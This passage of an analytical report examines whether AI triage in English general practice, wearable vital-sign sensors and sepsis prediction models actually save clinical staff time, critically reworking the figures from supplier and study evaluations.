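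For staff, it matters more how much the software is allowed to decide.

| | Doctor reads everything | Software flags urgent requests | Software sorts and books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Metro Group | PATCHS with its AI add-on | Smart Triage, GP Triage |
| Who judges urgency | A senior doctor | Staff, with automatic warnings | The software |
| Who books | Staff | Staff | The patient, from slots the software offers, or the software itself |
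| Work left for staff | Reading every request | Reading every request, in a better order | Exceptions, and patients who can't use the form |

Software that only flags requests may make care safer, but it saves little reading. Shaw and colleagues write that people still review the final decisions in AI triage, and that fully automated systems are not widespread in the NHS. Some practices have gone further, however.

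### What the evaluations of products measured

*AI-powered triage boosts patient access* (Griffiths, 2024) reports the results of the most cited evaluation, which concerns Smart Triage at the Groves Medical Centre in New Malden, on the edge of London. The company Unity Insights compared the practice before and after it introduced the software, between October 2023 and February 2024. Health Innovation Kent Surrey Sussex, one of 15 NHS-backed networks that promote new technology, paid for the work.

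The average wait for a pre-bookable appointment fell from 11 days to three. The share of patients booked in for the same day fell from 62% to 19%. The software allocated 91% of appointments without staff involvement, and phone calls at peak hours fell by 47%. The practice delivered 8% more consultations a day without extra staff, and GPs lengthened their appointments from 10 minutes to 15. Patient satisfaction fell from 93% to 89%, according to Suwar.

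These staffing figures are hard to reconcile. If GPs held all the consultations, holding 8% more and giving each 15 minutes instead of 10 would take 62% more appointment time. Doctors could have saved some time by no longer reading requests, but probably not that much. Nurses, pharmacists and other staff may have held many of the consultations, or some people may have worked longer. Griffiths gives no figures for staff hours, so "without extra staff" means only that the practice did not hire. The evaluation covered one practice and had no control group, so it can't separate the software's effects from those of anything else that changed that winter.

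The supplier GP Triage makes a more direct claim about doctors' time. Its article *GP Practice saved 30 hours a week, £163,000 a year* (2026) reports that Langton Medical Group in Lichfield, which has about 14,000 patients and had used the software for five months, has removed 30 hours of GP triage a week. The figure is plausible. At two minutes a request, it represents about 180 requests a day, fewer than Metro Group's doctors faced. But it is the practice's own estimate, and nobody appears to have timed the work before or after. The article equates the 30 hours with four GP sessions, but a full-time salaried GP normally works nine sessions in 37.5 hours, which would make it about seven.

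The £163,000 is the value of the doctors' time, at a little over £100 an hour. The article mentions no cut in posts or pay and says the practice met rising demand with the same team, which is stretching staff. The practice would save the money only if it employed fewer doctors or avoided hiring one.

The supplier says its system has handled over 27 million triages, with no recorded safety incidents and about 97% agreement with GPs. At that rate, GPs would have disagreed with the software about 800,000 times. Most of those disagreements may have been harmless, but the absence of any recorded incidents suggests that few people were looking for them.

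There is little independent evidence on AI triage in general practice. Alamoudi and colleagues looked at the 22 studies in a recent review of AI triage and found that 19 used real patient data from emergency departments or hospitals. The other three concerned primary care but relied on invented cases or interviews. None tested AI triage on real patients in routine general practice.

A randomised study of the PATCHS add-on should help fill the gap. ISRCTN's *AI triage in general practice* (2024), a trial registry entry, describes a plan for a year-long comparison of at least 20 practices with the add-on and at least 20 without it. The study was due to end in April 2026, and the entry lists no results. The main measure is the share of urgent and emergency requests that staff complete late, and effects on workload are secondary. Any control practice can ask for the add-on during the study, which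 could weaken the comparison. Ben Brown, who leads the study and co-wrote the paper by Alamoudi and colleagues, also led an earlier project to test PATCHS, according to NIHR ARC Greater Manchester's *Patient Automated Triage and Clinical Hub Scheduling system (PATCHS)*.

### Why waits can fall when staff hours do not

A patient's waiting time depends on how many people are in the queue and how fast the practice sees them. Suppose a practice sees 100 patients a day, gets 100 requests a day and has 1,100 patients already waiting. Each new patient waits 11 days. If the practice sees eight more patients a day without extra staff hours, perhaps by filling slots that used to go unused, the queue shrinks by 800 in 100 working days and the wait falls to about three days.

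The average wait can also fall because the mix of patients in the queue changes. At the Groves, most patients used to get a same-day appointment, and the 11-day wait applied only to the other 38%. After the change, 81% of patients went into the pre-bookable queue, including many who would previously have been seen the same day. If same-day patients waited no days and everyone else waited the average, the mean wait for all patients fell from about 4.2 days to 2.4, or by about 42%. This is still a clear improvement, but well short of the 73% fall that the evaluation reports for pre-bookable appointments.

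Sorting by urgency mostly changes when patients are seen. Visiba's *AI enabled triage at the front door of primary care* gives the supplier's results for 336 patients who had used same-day services. The software classified 27% as needing care that day or sooner, 60% as able to wait from a day to a month, and 13% as suitable for self-care. If the software was right, a practice could spread its work more evenly over the week, but almost nine in ten of these patients would still need staff time.

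Software can reduce staff hours only if it removes work, such as reading forms, answering the phone or holding appointments that patients did not need. There is some evidence of this at The Groves, where peak phone calls nearly halved and 70% fewer patients needed a repeat appointment, although longer appointments may explain part of the fall in repeat appointments. The practice seems to have used the time it gained for more and longer consultations.

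### The rule that keeps online requests open all day

Until October 2025, practices could switch off their online forms when they had as many requests as they could handle. Since then, they have had to keep the forms available throughout core hours, from 8am to 6.30pm, according to NHS England's *Recent changes to the GP Contract* (2025). The rule covers non-urgent appointment requests, questions about medicines and administrative requests. The government wanted to end the "8am scramble", in which patients all phone at once for the day's appointments. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *GP Contract* (2025), more online requests would also keep phone lines quieter for those who need to call.

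The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' trade union, accepted the change in February 2025 on condition that "necessary safeguards" would be in place. It entered a formal dispute when the rule began, arguing that these were not in place, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions on the 1 October 2025 contract changes*. The BMA expected a "temporary spike" in demand rather than a sustained rise, according to Pulse's *All-day online consultations will only cause ‘temporary’ GP demand spike, says BMA*. But it also warned of waiting lists and said GPs were already well above its recommended limit of 25 patient contacts a day, according to Digital Health News' *BMA warns GP online consultation changes may cause waiting lists*.

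The BMA's *Survey of GP practices in England* (2025), published in November, received replies from 1,341 practices, about 22% of those in England. Of the practices that replied, 73% said they had changed how they worked because of the rule and 42% said they had cut face-to-face appointments. The union also reports that 74% of "these practices" had more work and 54% had longer working hours, but it is unclear which practices it means. If it means those that had changed how they worked, about 54% of all the practices that replied had more work. Practices with complaints were probably more likely to respond to a union in dispute with the government, and nobody checked their answers against logged hours.

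General practices in England received 8.3 million online requests in October 2025, or about 59 per practice on each working day. At two minutes each, reading them would take a practice about two hours a day. The national count can't show how much of this work the rule created, because numbers had been rising for two years before the rule and some online requests replace phone calls. At the Groves, the share of requests that began by phone fell from 88% to 18%.

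Doctors' most serious objection is about safety. In the survey, 70% of practices had received medically inappropriate requests, mostly urgent problems submitted as routine. One patient wrote in at 6.20pm, ten minutes before closing, with a high fever and breathlessness, and had to be taken to hospital by ambulance and treated for sepsis. When the software refused a form because of a patient's answers, some patients changed their answers and submitted it again. Staff in the ESTEEM practices had reported the opposite problem, that patients exaggerated their symptoms to get an appointment. Both kinds of inaccurate answer can mislead triage software that relies on what patients report.

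The BMA wants practices to be able to pause online requests when they are overwhelmed, while keeping phones and reception open. NHS England points out that the rule only requires practices to accept non-urgent requests online, and that patients have had the right to phone or walk in throughout core hours since 2004. According to Pulse, the BMA's own guidance allows staff to leave routine requests that arrive late in the day until the next working morning. That helps with workload, but a practice has to read a request to know that it is routine.

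NHS England also promotes practices where all-day access has worked. Its *Elmtree Medical Centre* describes a practice in Stockton-on-Tees that has grown from 5,000 to over 18,000 patients and sends online requests straight to clinicians, which eases the load on reception. This may suit the practice, but it shifts the sorting from receptionists to more expensive staff.

Suppliers of automated triage agree with part of the doctors' complaint. In Digital Health News' *Smart Triage shines and sets Rapid Health apart from competitors* (2024), Carmelo Insalaco, the head of Rapid Health, said that with an ordinary online form "some human has to do some work at the practice" afterwards, and that opening an unrestricted new channel increases demand. He proposes letting software do the sorting and booking. But Rapid Health's *Better manage patient demand with smarter triage in primary care* also advertised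 switching off online access when same-day appointments ran out, a kind of control that the new rule restricts.

The government is adding AI triage to the NHS App, the health service's national app for patients. *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul* (Stan, 2026) reports that the tool will direct people to a GP, a pharmacy or an emergency department, and should reach 200,000 people in its first year. Health leaders have questioned the evidence for it. Shaw and colleagues are evaluating AI triage for the government but do not expect to finish until January 2027.

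### What family doctors do with the time they save

Ministers hope that doctors will use the time AI saves them to see more patients. In focus groups, however, GPs said they used it mainly to rest and to work less overtime, according to *How are GPs using AI?* by the Nuffield Trust, a health research charity. One senior doctor estimated that an AI scribe saved about an hour of administration a day. The Trust also worked with the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) on a survey of 2,108 GPs, 28% of whom used AI at work, according to RCGP's *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work*.

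This evidence is weaker than a time log. How doctors used their time came up in the focus groups, not in the survey, and much of the discussion was about AI scribes, for which doctors' estimates of time saved often differ from the logged savings. Doctors may also use time saved by triage differently, because triage software frees part of the working day, while a scribe often shortens evening paperwork. At the Groves, GPs moved to longer appointments after the practice introduced the software. At Langton, the administrative manager said in the article by GP Triage that GPs were "doing what they want to do" instead of reviewing forms, which does not show how they spent the time.

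Less overtime would be hard to see in staffing statistics. GPs often aren't paid hourly for overtime, so a doctor who goes home an hour earlier sees the same number of patients for the same pay. A health department that counts appointments would find no gain, but the doctor may be more likely to stay in the job. Many GPs also have reasons to spend spare time on the patients they already see. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, reports in *AI and smarter systems help doctors reclaim time for patients* that 60% of GPs found it difficult at least once a week to provide the level of care they wanted.

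## Wearable sensors on hospital wards

Nurses on an ordinary hospital ward do most of their monitoring in rounds. Several times a day, a nurse or assistant measures each patient's vital signs (temperature, pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate and blood oxygen level). In England they also check whether the patient is alert or newly confused. A patient whose readings add up to a high early warning score gets more frequent checks and perhaps a visit from a doctor. Wearable sensors can take some of these readings without anyone at the bedside. The systems described here mostly show nurses the numbers or apply fixed thresholds to them. The next section covers software that predicts a patient's decline from such readings.

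### How long a round takes

For *How long do nursing staff take to measure and record patients' vital signs* (2021), Dall'Ora and colleagues timed 715 sets of readings on 16 wards in four hospitals in the south of England. A set took 5 minutes 1 second on average, including time spent fetching equipment and dealing with faults such as a broken machine. The time at the bedside alone was 3 minutes 45 seconds. With every interruption included, such as a relative's question, a set took 6 minutes 26 seconds. A hospital that wanted to show a large saving from sensors could raise its estimate by over two-thirds by using the longest of these times instead of the shortest.

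Estimates from Singapore are lower. *Nurse Led Vital Signs Monitoring Reduction Protocol*, from Ng Teng Fong General Hospital, gives three minutes per set of vital signs, or 817 minutes (nearly 14 hours) per ward per day. National University Hospital (2026) gives about two minutes per set.

Hospitals have already tried to speed up the rounds by replacing paper charts with electronic ones. Studies done soon after the change found that it saved time, but Dall'Ora and colleagues found no difference in time from paper on wards that had used electronic charts for years. They also found that assistants took about as long as registered nurses.

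A sensor would not always save time for the staff a hospital is shortest of. Registered nurses took 85% of the readings in some of the English hospitals and 13% in another. *Implications for Virtual Nursing Role Development in Acute Nursing Care* reports on 48 shifts of about 12 hours, during which observers followed nurses on three medical wards in Singapore. Registered nurses spent 5 minutes of a day shift and 17 minutes of a night shift measuring vital signs. Enrolled nurses, who have less training and do more of the washing and feeding, spent 33 minutes by day and 82 minutes by night. The last figure is rough because the observers followed only four enrolled nurses at night. On wards like these, even a perfect sensor would save registered nurses very little time.

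### What the sensors can and cannot read

No sensor in the four systems below takes all five standard readings.

| System and hospital | Pulse | Breathing rate | Oxygen | Blood pressure | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| viQtor armband, Eindhoven | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| BioButton chest patch, Houston | Yes | Yes | No | No | Skin only |
| Smartwatch, Singapore | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
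| Chest patch and wrist oximeter, Oxford | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The readings also vary in quality. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (Shaw, Shaw and Janes, 2026) reviewed 67 studies from 19 countries. Pulse readings agreed best with standard equipment. Breathing rates were less reliable, especially when patients moved about, and the accuracy of oxygen, temperature and blood pressure readings varied by device. Flat batteries, poor skin contact and lost connections also left gaps in data that was meant to be continuous.

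If a ward's wearable sensors don't measure blood pressure or temperature, it can keep its rounds, with nurses still going to each bed with a cuff and a thermometer, or it can drop most rounds and take those readings less often.

### REQUEST, a surgical ward that dropped most of its rounds

Catharina Hospital in Eindhoven, which served as a comparison in the Dutch heart failure study, took the second course on a surgical ward. *Remote Monitoring With a Reusable Device Upon Implementation on a Surgical Department* (Jerry, Bouwman and colleagues, 2026) reports on this study, called REQUEST. Patients wore an armband that sent readings every five minutes, which appeared in their records. For the first three months, nurses continued their usual one round per shift. After a month of evaluation, the armband became the main source of readings for four months, and nurses measured by hand only when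 they saw a reason to. The paper gives the number of monitored patients as 392 in one place and 622 in another. SmartQare, which makes the armband, supplied the devices.

Thirty nurses rated their workload on a nine-point scale. The average score was 5.46 at the start, 5.61 early in the project, 3.87 in the middle and 4.62 at the end. The abstract reports a fall from 5.46 to 3.87, which compares the start with the lowest later score. Nearly half of that improvement had gone by the end, and the remaining difference from the start could be due to chance.

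Conditions on the ward may partly explain this pattern. The early score came while nurses were handling the armbands on top of their normal rounds, so one would not expect relief yet. The later rise may reflect technical problems. In a focus group after eight months, nurses complained of missing data, repeated malfunctions and waits of up to four hours before a newly connected patient's readings appeared. Enthusiasm for the new device may also have faded.

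Other explanations do not involve the armband. The ward may have been quieter or better staffed in the middle of the project, and Jerry and colleagues did not adjust the scores for either. The mix of nurses who answered may also have changed. The paper's statistics imply about 90 completed questionnaires over the four time points, an average of 22 to 23 each time, so some of the 30 nurses must have missed at least one.

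Because the study had no comparison ward, it can't separate these causes. The average score rose by 0.75 between the third and fourth points, while patients were still wearing the armband, so something other than having the device can change the score by about half as much as the improvement reported in the abstract.

The count of manual checks is firmer evidence. Over 1,562 patient-days, nurses took 1,748 sets of readings by hand, or 1.1 per patient per day, where the hospital's rules had required three. Jerry and colleagues calculate that this saved 10.1 minutes per patient per day, or 263 hours in all. But they compared the manual checks with the number the rules required, not the number nurses had previously done. If nurses had been completing 80% of the required checks, the saving would be about seven minutes.

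Even the full 263 hours is only about an hour a day for the whole ward over the nine-month study. If all of it fell in the four months when the armband replaced the rounds, it is about two hours a day, or 40 minutes a shift shared among the nurses on duty. The calculation leaves out the time nurses spent fitting and charging the armbands and looking at the readings.

Nurses also took blood pressure and temperature, which the armband does not measure, roughly once a day instead of three times, unless they were worried about a patient. The ward was therefore delivering somewhat different care in less time, and to say that the armband replaced nurses' work, one would have to show that the missing readings did not matter. The researchers report no rise in intensive care admissions, but a single ward would have few of these anyway.

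### Where the work goes

Of the 36 studies of nurses' workflow in the review by Shaw and colleagues, 22 reported benefits, 11 mixed effects and 3 mainly harm. The reviewers conclude that the sensors mostly redistributed work rather than simply reducing it. They did not grade the quality of the studies, so a survey of 15 nurses counts as much as a trial in the tally, which also doesn't show how large the benefits were.

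Benefits were most common where the sensors replaced manual rounds, especially at night and for stable patients, and where readings went into the record automatically. Nurses no longer had to look for a free blood pressure machine or copy numbers from one screen to another. Results were worse where staff added the sensors but kept the manual rounds. *Process Evaluation of a Wireless Wearable Continuous Vital Signs Monitoring Intervention*, a study of two Dutch wards, concludes that hospitals should not run both because doing so adds to nurses' workload. Use of the system as intended also declined over time, more on the internal medicine ward than on the surgical one.

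In Eindhoven, most of the new work concerned the armband. Nurses had to connect it, check the battery, disconnect it at discharge and put it back after a shower. Fitting it too loosely or the wrong way round was a major cause of lost data. Some colleagues forgot to connect or disconnect patients, which left work for the next shift. Nurses also had to check the readings, which the ward scheduled three times a day in the nursing plan. The 10.1 minutes saved per patient per day would disappear if each check of the readings, with its share of fitting and charging, took about three and a half minutes. The checks probably took less, but nobody timed them.

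Alerts are the other large source of new work. Of the 48 studies in the review that examined alerts, 30 reported mainly negative effects. Movement or a slipping sensor can produce an abnormal reading in a healthy patient, and a nurse then has to check the patient. Some hospitals switched the alerts off because staff could not keep up with them. Others cut the number of alerts by more than 90%, for example by averaging readings over several minutes or sending an alert only when a reading stayed abnormal.

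The Eindhoven ward largely avoided this problem because its system gave nurses few prompts. But staff had to remember to check the screens, and they did so less consistently in the afternoons. Early on, nurses asked for automatic alerts for abnormal readings. The sensors are of little use unless staff spend time either responding to alerts or checking screens.

On wards where assistants used to do the rounds, alerts also shift work to registered nurses. *Nurses’ experiences with inhospital continuous monitoring of vital signs in general wards*, a review of nine interview-based and similar studies, found that nurses felt more secure when sensors monitored their patients. They also had less contact with patients, and some felt overloaded with data.

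### Randomised trials

*Evaluating Wireless Vital Parameter Continuous Monitoring for Critically Ill Patients* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which unstable patients on two Italian internal medicine wards received either wireless monitoring or manual checks at least four times a day. The wireless system compared readings with thresholds that staff set at the start of monitoring. Nurses spent an average of 24.4 minutes per patient per day measuring vital signs in the manual group and none in the wireless group.

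The manual figure is believable, since it comes to about six minutes for each of four checks. The zero is harder to accept as a measure of work. Fifteen of the 68 patients in the wireless group had the device removed because it was uncomfortable, and someone would then have had to take their readings by hand. Nurses also had to fit the devices and respond to alerts, and some complained of frequent non-urgent alerts. The zero seems to cover only the task that the device took over.

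The trial stopped early because of the COVID-19 pandemic, with 135 of the planned 296 patients. Major complications affected 31.2% of the wireless group and 37.5% of the manual group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial did not test whether the wards could manage with fewer nurses.

Other trials have focused on patient safety, and their designs make it hard to learn much about staffing. In a London trial of 200 surgical patients, described in *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration*, every patient wears sensors, but staff receive alerts for only half of the patients. As a sensible precaution, nurses still take manual readings every four to six hours in both groups, so the sensors can only add to their work.

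A larger trial at Wake Forest University in North Carolina covered 798 patients recovering from surgery. Two wards alternated between months when clinicians could see the continuous readings and months when they could not (HealthDay, *Continuous postoperative monitoring reduces duration of oxygen desaturation*, 2026). Patients spent about 30 minutes less with low blood oxygen when clinicians could see the data, but the time they spent with low blood pressure or a fast pulse did not change significantly (Paone, 2026). A Saudi trial that began in February 2026 is due to enrol 13,160 patients and will measure deaths and heart or lung failure (Clinical Trials Finder, *Wireless Monitoring for Clinical Deterioration*). If it shows that sensors prevent deaths, hospitals may buy them whether or not they save staff time.

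Northwestern Memorial Hospital in Chicago has registered a trial to test whether a set of wireless sensors reduces the time nurses spend measuring vital signs at the bedside, according to FindATrial's *Using a wireless ANNE One vital-sign device array*.

### Fewer checks at night

Night rounds are the most obvious to drop because they wake patients who are often stable. The Singapore observers also found that they take up much of the time night staff spend measuring patients. Sensors do not remove these rounds unless the hospital also changes its schedule.

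During the pandemic, nurses on three wards in Oxford could put a chest patch and a wrist oxygen sensor on patients with COVID-19 and see the readings on a screen at the nurses' station. Vollam, Roman and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evaluation of a Real-Time Wearable System for Monitoring In-Hospital Ambulatory Patients*, analysed the records of 144 patients. The typical gap between manual checks was 159 minutes without the sensors and 198 minutes with them. After the researchers allowed for how ill the patients were, the difference shrank from 39 minutes to under 15. For a stable patient, that means about one fewer check every three days. If a check takes five minutes, that saves less than two minutes a day. The saving may have mattered more on these wards, because nurses had to put on protective clothing before entering a patient's room. Nurses also chose whom to monitor and when, so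 the sensors may not have caused even this small change.

Singapore's National University Hospital ran a month-long smartwatch pilot in 2026 in which nurses kept to their usual schedule and wrote down the watch's readings. Patients with and without the watch woke about three times a night. Two of 30 patients with the watch said the checks woke them, compared with five of 30 without it, but these numbers are too small to prove a difference. The hospital expects each check to take about 40 seconds instead of two minutes once the watch sends its readings straight to the record, which would save about eight minutes per patient per day at six checks a day.

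Between April 2023 and February 2024, Houston Methodist, a group of eight hospitals in Texas, introduced a chest patch that monitors vital signs across about 2,700 beds (Nguyen, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Wireless Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Across an 8-Hospital Health System*). Several units then lengthened the gap between manual night checks from four hours to six or eight. Nurses still needed to do some manual checks because the patch does not measure oxygen or blood pressure.

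Staff estimated that the longer gaps between checks saved about four hours per nursing shift, but nobody timed this. Over a 12-hour night, checking every six or eight hours instead of every four removes one to one and a half checks per patient. At five minutes each, four hours would be the total saving for a unit of 32 to 48 patients, not for one nurse. A nurse or assistant looking after five patients would save about half an hour.

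As far as Nguyen and colleagues report, the hospital group did not use the saved time to cut posts. Patient care assistants spent more time helping patients with moving about and personal care, which is an example of stretching staff. But the group also needed people to watch the new data. Technicians at a central monitoring office review each alert around the clock, dismiss about half and pass the rest to a nurse in the group's remote intensive care team, who contacts the ward if necessary. The group enlarged the central team by moving staff from telemetry (continuous heart monitoring), which it had cut back. Some of the work saved on the wards therefore moved to the central office, and without a count of the hours worked there, it is unclear whether the total fell.

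The alerts follow fixed limits, which the group loosened after staff complained. At first, a breathing rate below 11 breaths a minute set off an alert, often for patients who were just asleep. The group lowered that limit to eight, raised the upper limit for the pulse from 115 to 120 beats a minute, and stopped sending alerts for skin temperature alone.

A hospital can also check patients less often without buying sensors. Ng Teng Fong General Hospital let nurses check patients with low early warning scores every eight hours instead of every four. This removes three checks a day, which at the hospital's figure of three minutes each could save nine minutes per patient per day, almost as much as the armbands in Eindhoven. At first, nurses followed the new schedule in only 58.6% of cases. Sensors may make staff more willing to leave a sleeping patient alone and may catch a sudden decline between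 checks, but a fair test of the time they save would compare them with a ward that checks its stable patients less often without sensors.

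## Software that predicts deterioration and sepsis

Prediction software uses data already in a patient's electronic record to estimate how likely the patient is to get much worse over the next few hours. Researchers call this deterioration and usually measure it by outcomes such as an unplanned transfer to intensive care or a death on the ward. One common cause is sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Each year, about 350,000 American adults with sepsis die in hospital or leave for hospice care, according to official estimates reported by The Colorado Sun (2023). The early signs of sepsis, such as fever and a fast pulse, also occur in many milder illnesses.

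The software takes no measurements, so it does not reduce nurses' rounds. In the net-time formula, it saves no routine work, and every alert takes staff time. It can save staff time only indirectly, if patients treated earlier need less care later.

### From the record to a risk score

Kaiser Permanente, which runs 21 hospitals in northern California, built a model called Advance Alert Monitor. Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, explain that its developers trained it on 649,418 hospital stays, in 19,153 of which the patient deteriorated. The model uses logistic regression, a statistical method that gives each item in the record a weight, adds up the weighted items and converts the sum into a probability. The items include laboratory results, vital signs, alertness and long-term illnesses. The conversion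 works like this:

Risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−sum))

Suppose a typical ward patient has a sum of −4, which is a risk of 1.8%. A fast pulse adds 1.0 and a poor kidney test adds 0.6. The sum rises to −2.4 and the risk to 8.3%. (These weights are invented.)

Every hour, Kaiser's system recalculates each patient's risk of deteriorating in the next 12 hours, and it sends an alert when that risk reaches 8%. At this threshold, it generates one new alert a day for every 35 patients and catches 49% of deteriorations. A lower threshold would catch more deteriorations but also produce more false alerts.

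The current sepsis model from Epic Systems, whose electronic records many American hospitals use, is a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Its inputs include age, diagnoses, laboratory values, nursing assessments and medicines, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Hospitals often use such models alongside much simpler formulas that involve no machine learning. For example, the shock index, which dates from 1967, is the pulse divided by the upper blood pressure reading.

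### Why most alerts are false

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 20 have or will soon develop sepsis. A model correctly flags 14 of them and wrongly flags 98 of the other 980 (10%). Staff must check all 112 flagged patients, or eight for each true case. If each check takes ten minutes, the alerts take 18.7 hours of nursing time, or 80 minutes per true case.

The ten minutes is a reasonable assumption. A remote nurse at UCHealth, a Colorado hospital group, can review data for 50 to 75 patients per shift, according to *UCHealth’s virtual health center* (Goldberg, Kao and colleagues, 2024). Over a 12-hour shift, that is about 10 to 14 minutes per patient.

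The false alerts are so numerous because sepsis is rare. The same model, with the same accuracy, gives very different results as the number of cases changes:

| Patients with sepsis, per 1,000 | True alerts | False alerts | Checks per true case | Nurse hours at ten minutes a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 99 | 15 | 17.7 |
| 20 | 14 | 98 | 8 | 18.7 |
| 100 | 70 | 90 | 2.3 | 26.7 |

A hospital can reduce the work by raising the alert threshold. If the model then flagged 10 of the 20 septic patients and 4% of the others, staff would get 49 alerts and make about five checks per true case, but the model would miss ten septic patients instead of six.

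The example also assumes one alert per patient. Epic's model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays above the threshold for a day produces 96 high scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that researchers often judge such models per patient. This method does not count these repeats. Hospitals can silence alerts for some hours after the first, but they may then miss a real change in the patient.

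### Two versions of the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on more than 38,000 hospital stays. The model raised alerts on 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition, according to Patient Safety Solutions. MedCity News (2021) reported that the model identified only 7% of the sepsis patients whom clinicians had missed.

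The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic had evaluated its sepsis model against billing codes, which the Michigan researchers considered an imprecise definition of sepsis. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so some of its warnings may have come after a doctor already suspected an infection.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital group can train on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still had the first version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report these figures in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They tested both versions on 227,091 visits to four American health systems, setting each to catch 60% of sepsis cases.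 Staff would have had to check 7 to 14 flagged patients for each true case with the first version and 4 to 8 with the second.

The second version still created very different workloads at different hospitals. The University of Michigan and MetroHealth in Cleveland both had about 270 patient visits a day, but by the study's figures, the model would have flagged about 51 patients a day at Michigan and 13 at MetroHealth. If each check took ten minutes, nurses would spend eight and a half hours a day on checks at Michigan and a little over two at MetroHealth. Michigan had more sepsis, but the model also wrongly flagged 17% of patients without sepsis there, compared with 4% at MetroHealth.

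Those figures count each patient once. When Wong and colleagues counted every high score, staff would have had to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. The study measured the model's accuracy, but not patients' outcomes or staff time. When the second version caught a case, its first warning typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, so earlier treatment is possible.

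### Alerts sent straight to ward staff

UCHealth first sent its alerts to the doctors and nurses treating the patients. In a three-month pilot, they caught sepsis no earlier than before, The Colorado Sun reports. Staff told CT Lin, the group's chief medical information officer, that they were "100% busy taking care of patients who are sick right now" and found it hard to think about someone who might get sick in 12 hours. Some nurses were so busy that they wrote vital signs on their arms and entered them at the end of the shift, which set off a burst of late alerts.

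A ward alert can also take up two people's time. At Stanford Hospital, an alert from Epic's general deterioration model went to both the nurse and the doctor, who were supposed to meet briefly and work through a checklist. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* reports that the hospital chose a threshold at which about one alert in five was correct and the model caught about one deterioration in five. If each meeting took ten minutes, staff would spend a combined 100 minutes for each correct alert.

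Some hospitals have nurses filter the alerts at the bedside instead. In San Diego emergency departments, nurses received sepsis alerts first and passed about 55% of them to doctors, according to *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*. This meant fewer alerts for doctors, who might each have 15 to 20 patients, but every alert still went to a nurse.

Staff may ignore alerts that take too much time. Escobar and colleagues cite a study by Bedoya and others in which an automated points score changed neither deaths nor intensive care admissions, and frontline nurses largely ignored the score.

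### Remote nurses who screen the alerts

Kaiser's two pilot hospitals showed the scores to ward clinicians. When Kaiser extended the system to its other 19 hospitals, it removed the scores from clinicians' screens and had a remote nurse review them instead (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, 2020, *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?*). The remote nurse reads each flagged patient's chart and, if the risk looks real, contacts the hospital's rapid-response nurse, who handles emergencies on the wards. That nurse assesses the patient and speaks to the doctor. The remote nurse then checks that the hospital has followed the procedure.

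Escobar and colleagues compared patients who reached the alert threshold at hospitals where the system was live with similar patients at hospitals where it was not yet live. Of the patients with live alerts, 15.8% died within 30 days, compared with 20.4% of the others. After adjustment for illness and other factors, patients with live alerts had a 16% lower risk of death and a 9% lower risk of intensive care admission. The researchers estimate that the programme prevented 520 deaths a year.

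The programme needed far more staff than its number of alerts would suggest. It handles about 16,000 alerts a year, or about two a day per hospital. Screening them at ten minutes each takes about 2,700 hours, but keeping even one remote nurse on duty at all times takes 8,760. Kaiser also dedicated 4.2 full-time equivalent rapid-response nurses to each hospital, according to *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. On a 40-hour week, that is enough to keep one nurse on duty at all times in each hospital, and it adds up to about 88 full-time posts across 21 hospitals. Those posts amount to more than 11 paid hours per alert, although these nurses also visit other high-risk patients, and some of the posts may have existed before the programme.

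The extra nurses may explain some of the fall in deaths. Escobar and colleagues could not separate the model's effect from the effects of the response teams, palliative care and training that came with it. They found no consistent changes in the treatments patients received and can't rule out a broader change in the hospitals' culture. They warn that many hospitals may be unable to copy the remote team, because Kaiser spread its cost over 21 sites.

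After its failed pilot, UCHealth also moved its alerts to remote nurses. Intensive care nurses now staff its Virtual Health Center in Aurora around the clock, and they read charts and look into rooms by camera before calling the ward. Each nurse watched 100 patients in 2017 and 1,000 by 2024, according to Goldberg and colleagues, although The Colorado Sun reported up to 500 in 2023. Nurses can cover so many patients only because software scans everyone and they open a small share of the charts.

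*The Case for Virtual Sepsis Surveillance and Intervention* (Davis, Faruki and colleagues, 2022) reports that among patients who developed sepsis after admission, the typical wait for antibiotics fell from 92 minutes to 59, and deaths fell from 30% to 21%. The study compared 335 cases before the change with 231 after it, without a control group. A hospital that looks harder for sepsis may also find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if treatment doesn't improve. UCHealth estimates that its sepsis alerts save 375 lives a year and its other deterioration tools more than 800, according to The Colorado Sun.

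A patient whom both the software and the remote nurse consider at risk has a better than even chance of deteriorating within 12 hours, according to UCHealth's *Artificial intelligence and human skill combine to help patients avoid ICU*. In the example of 1,000 patients, at even odds, the remote nurse would flag 28 patients as at risk if she discarded none of the 14 true cases.

| Work on 112 alerts, at ten minutes a check | Alerts go to the ward | A remote nurse screens first |
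|---|---|---|
| Remote nurse | none | 18.7 hours |
| Ward staff | 18.7 hours | 4.7 hours |
| Total | 18.7 hours | 23.3 hours |

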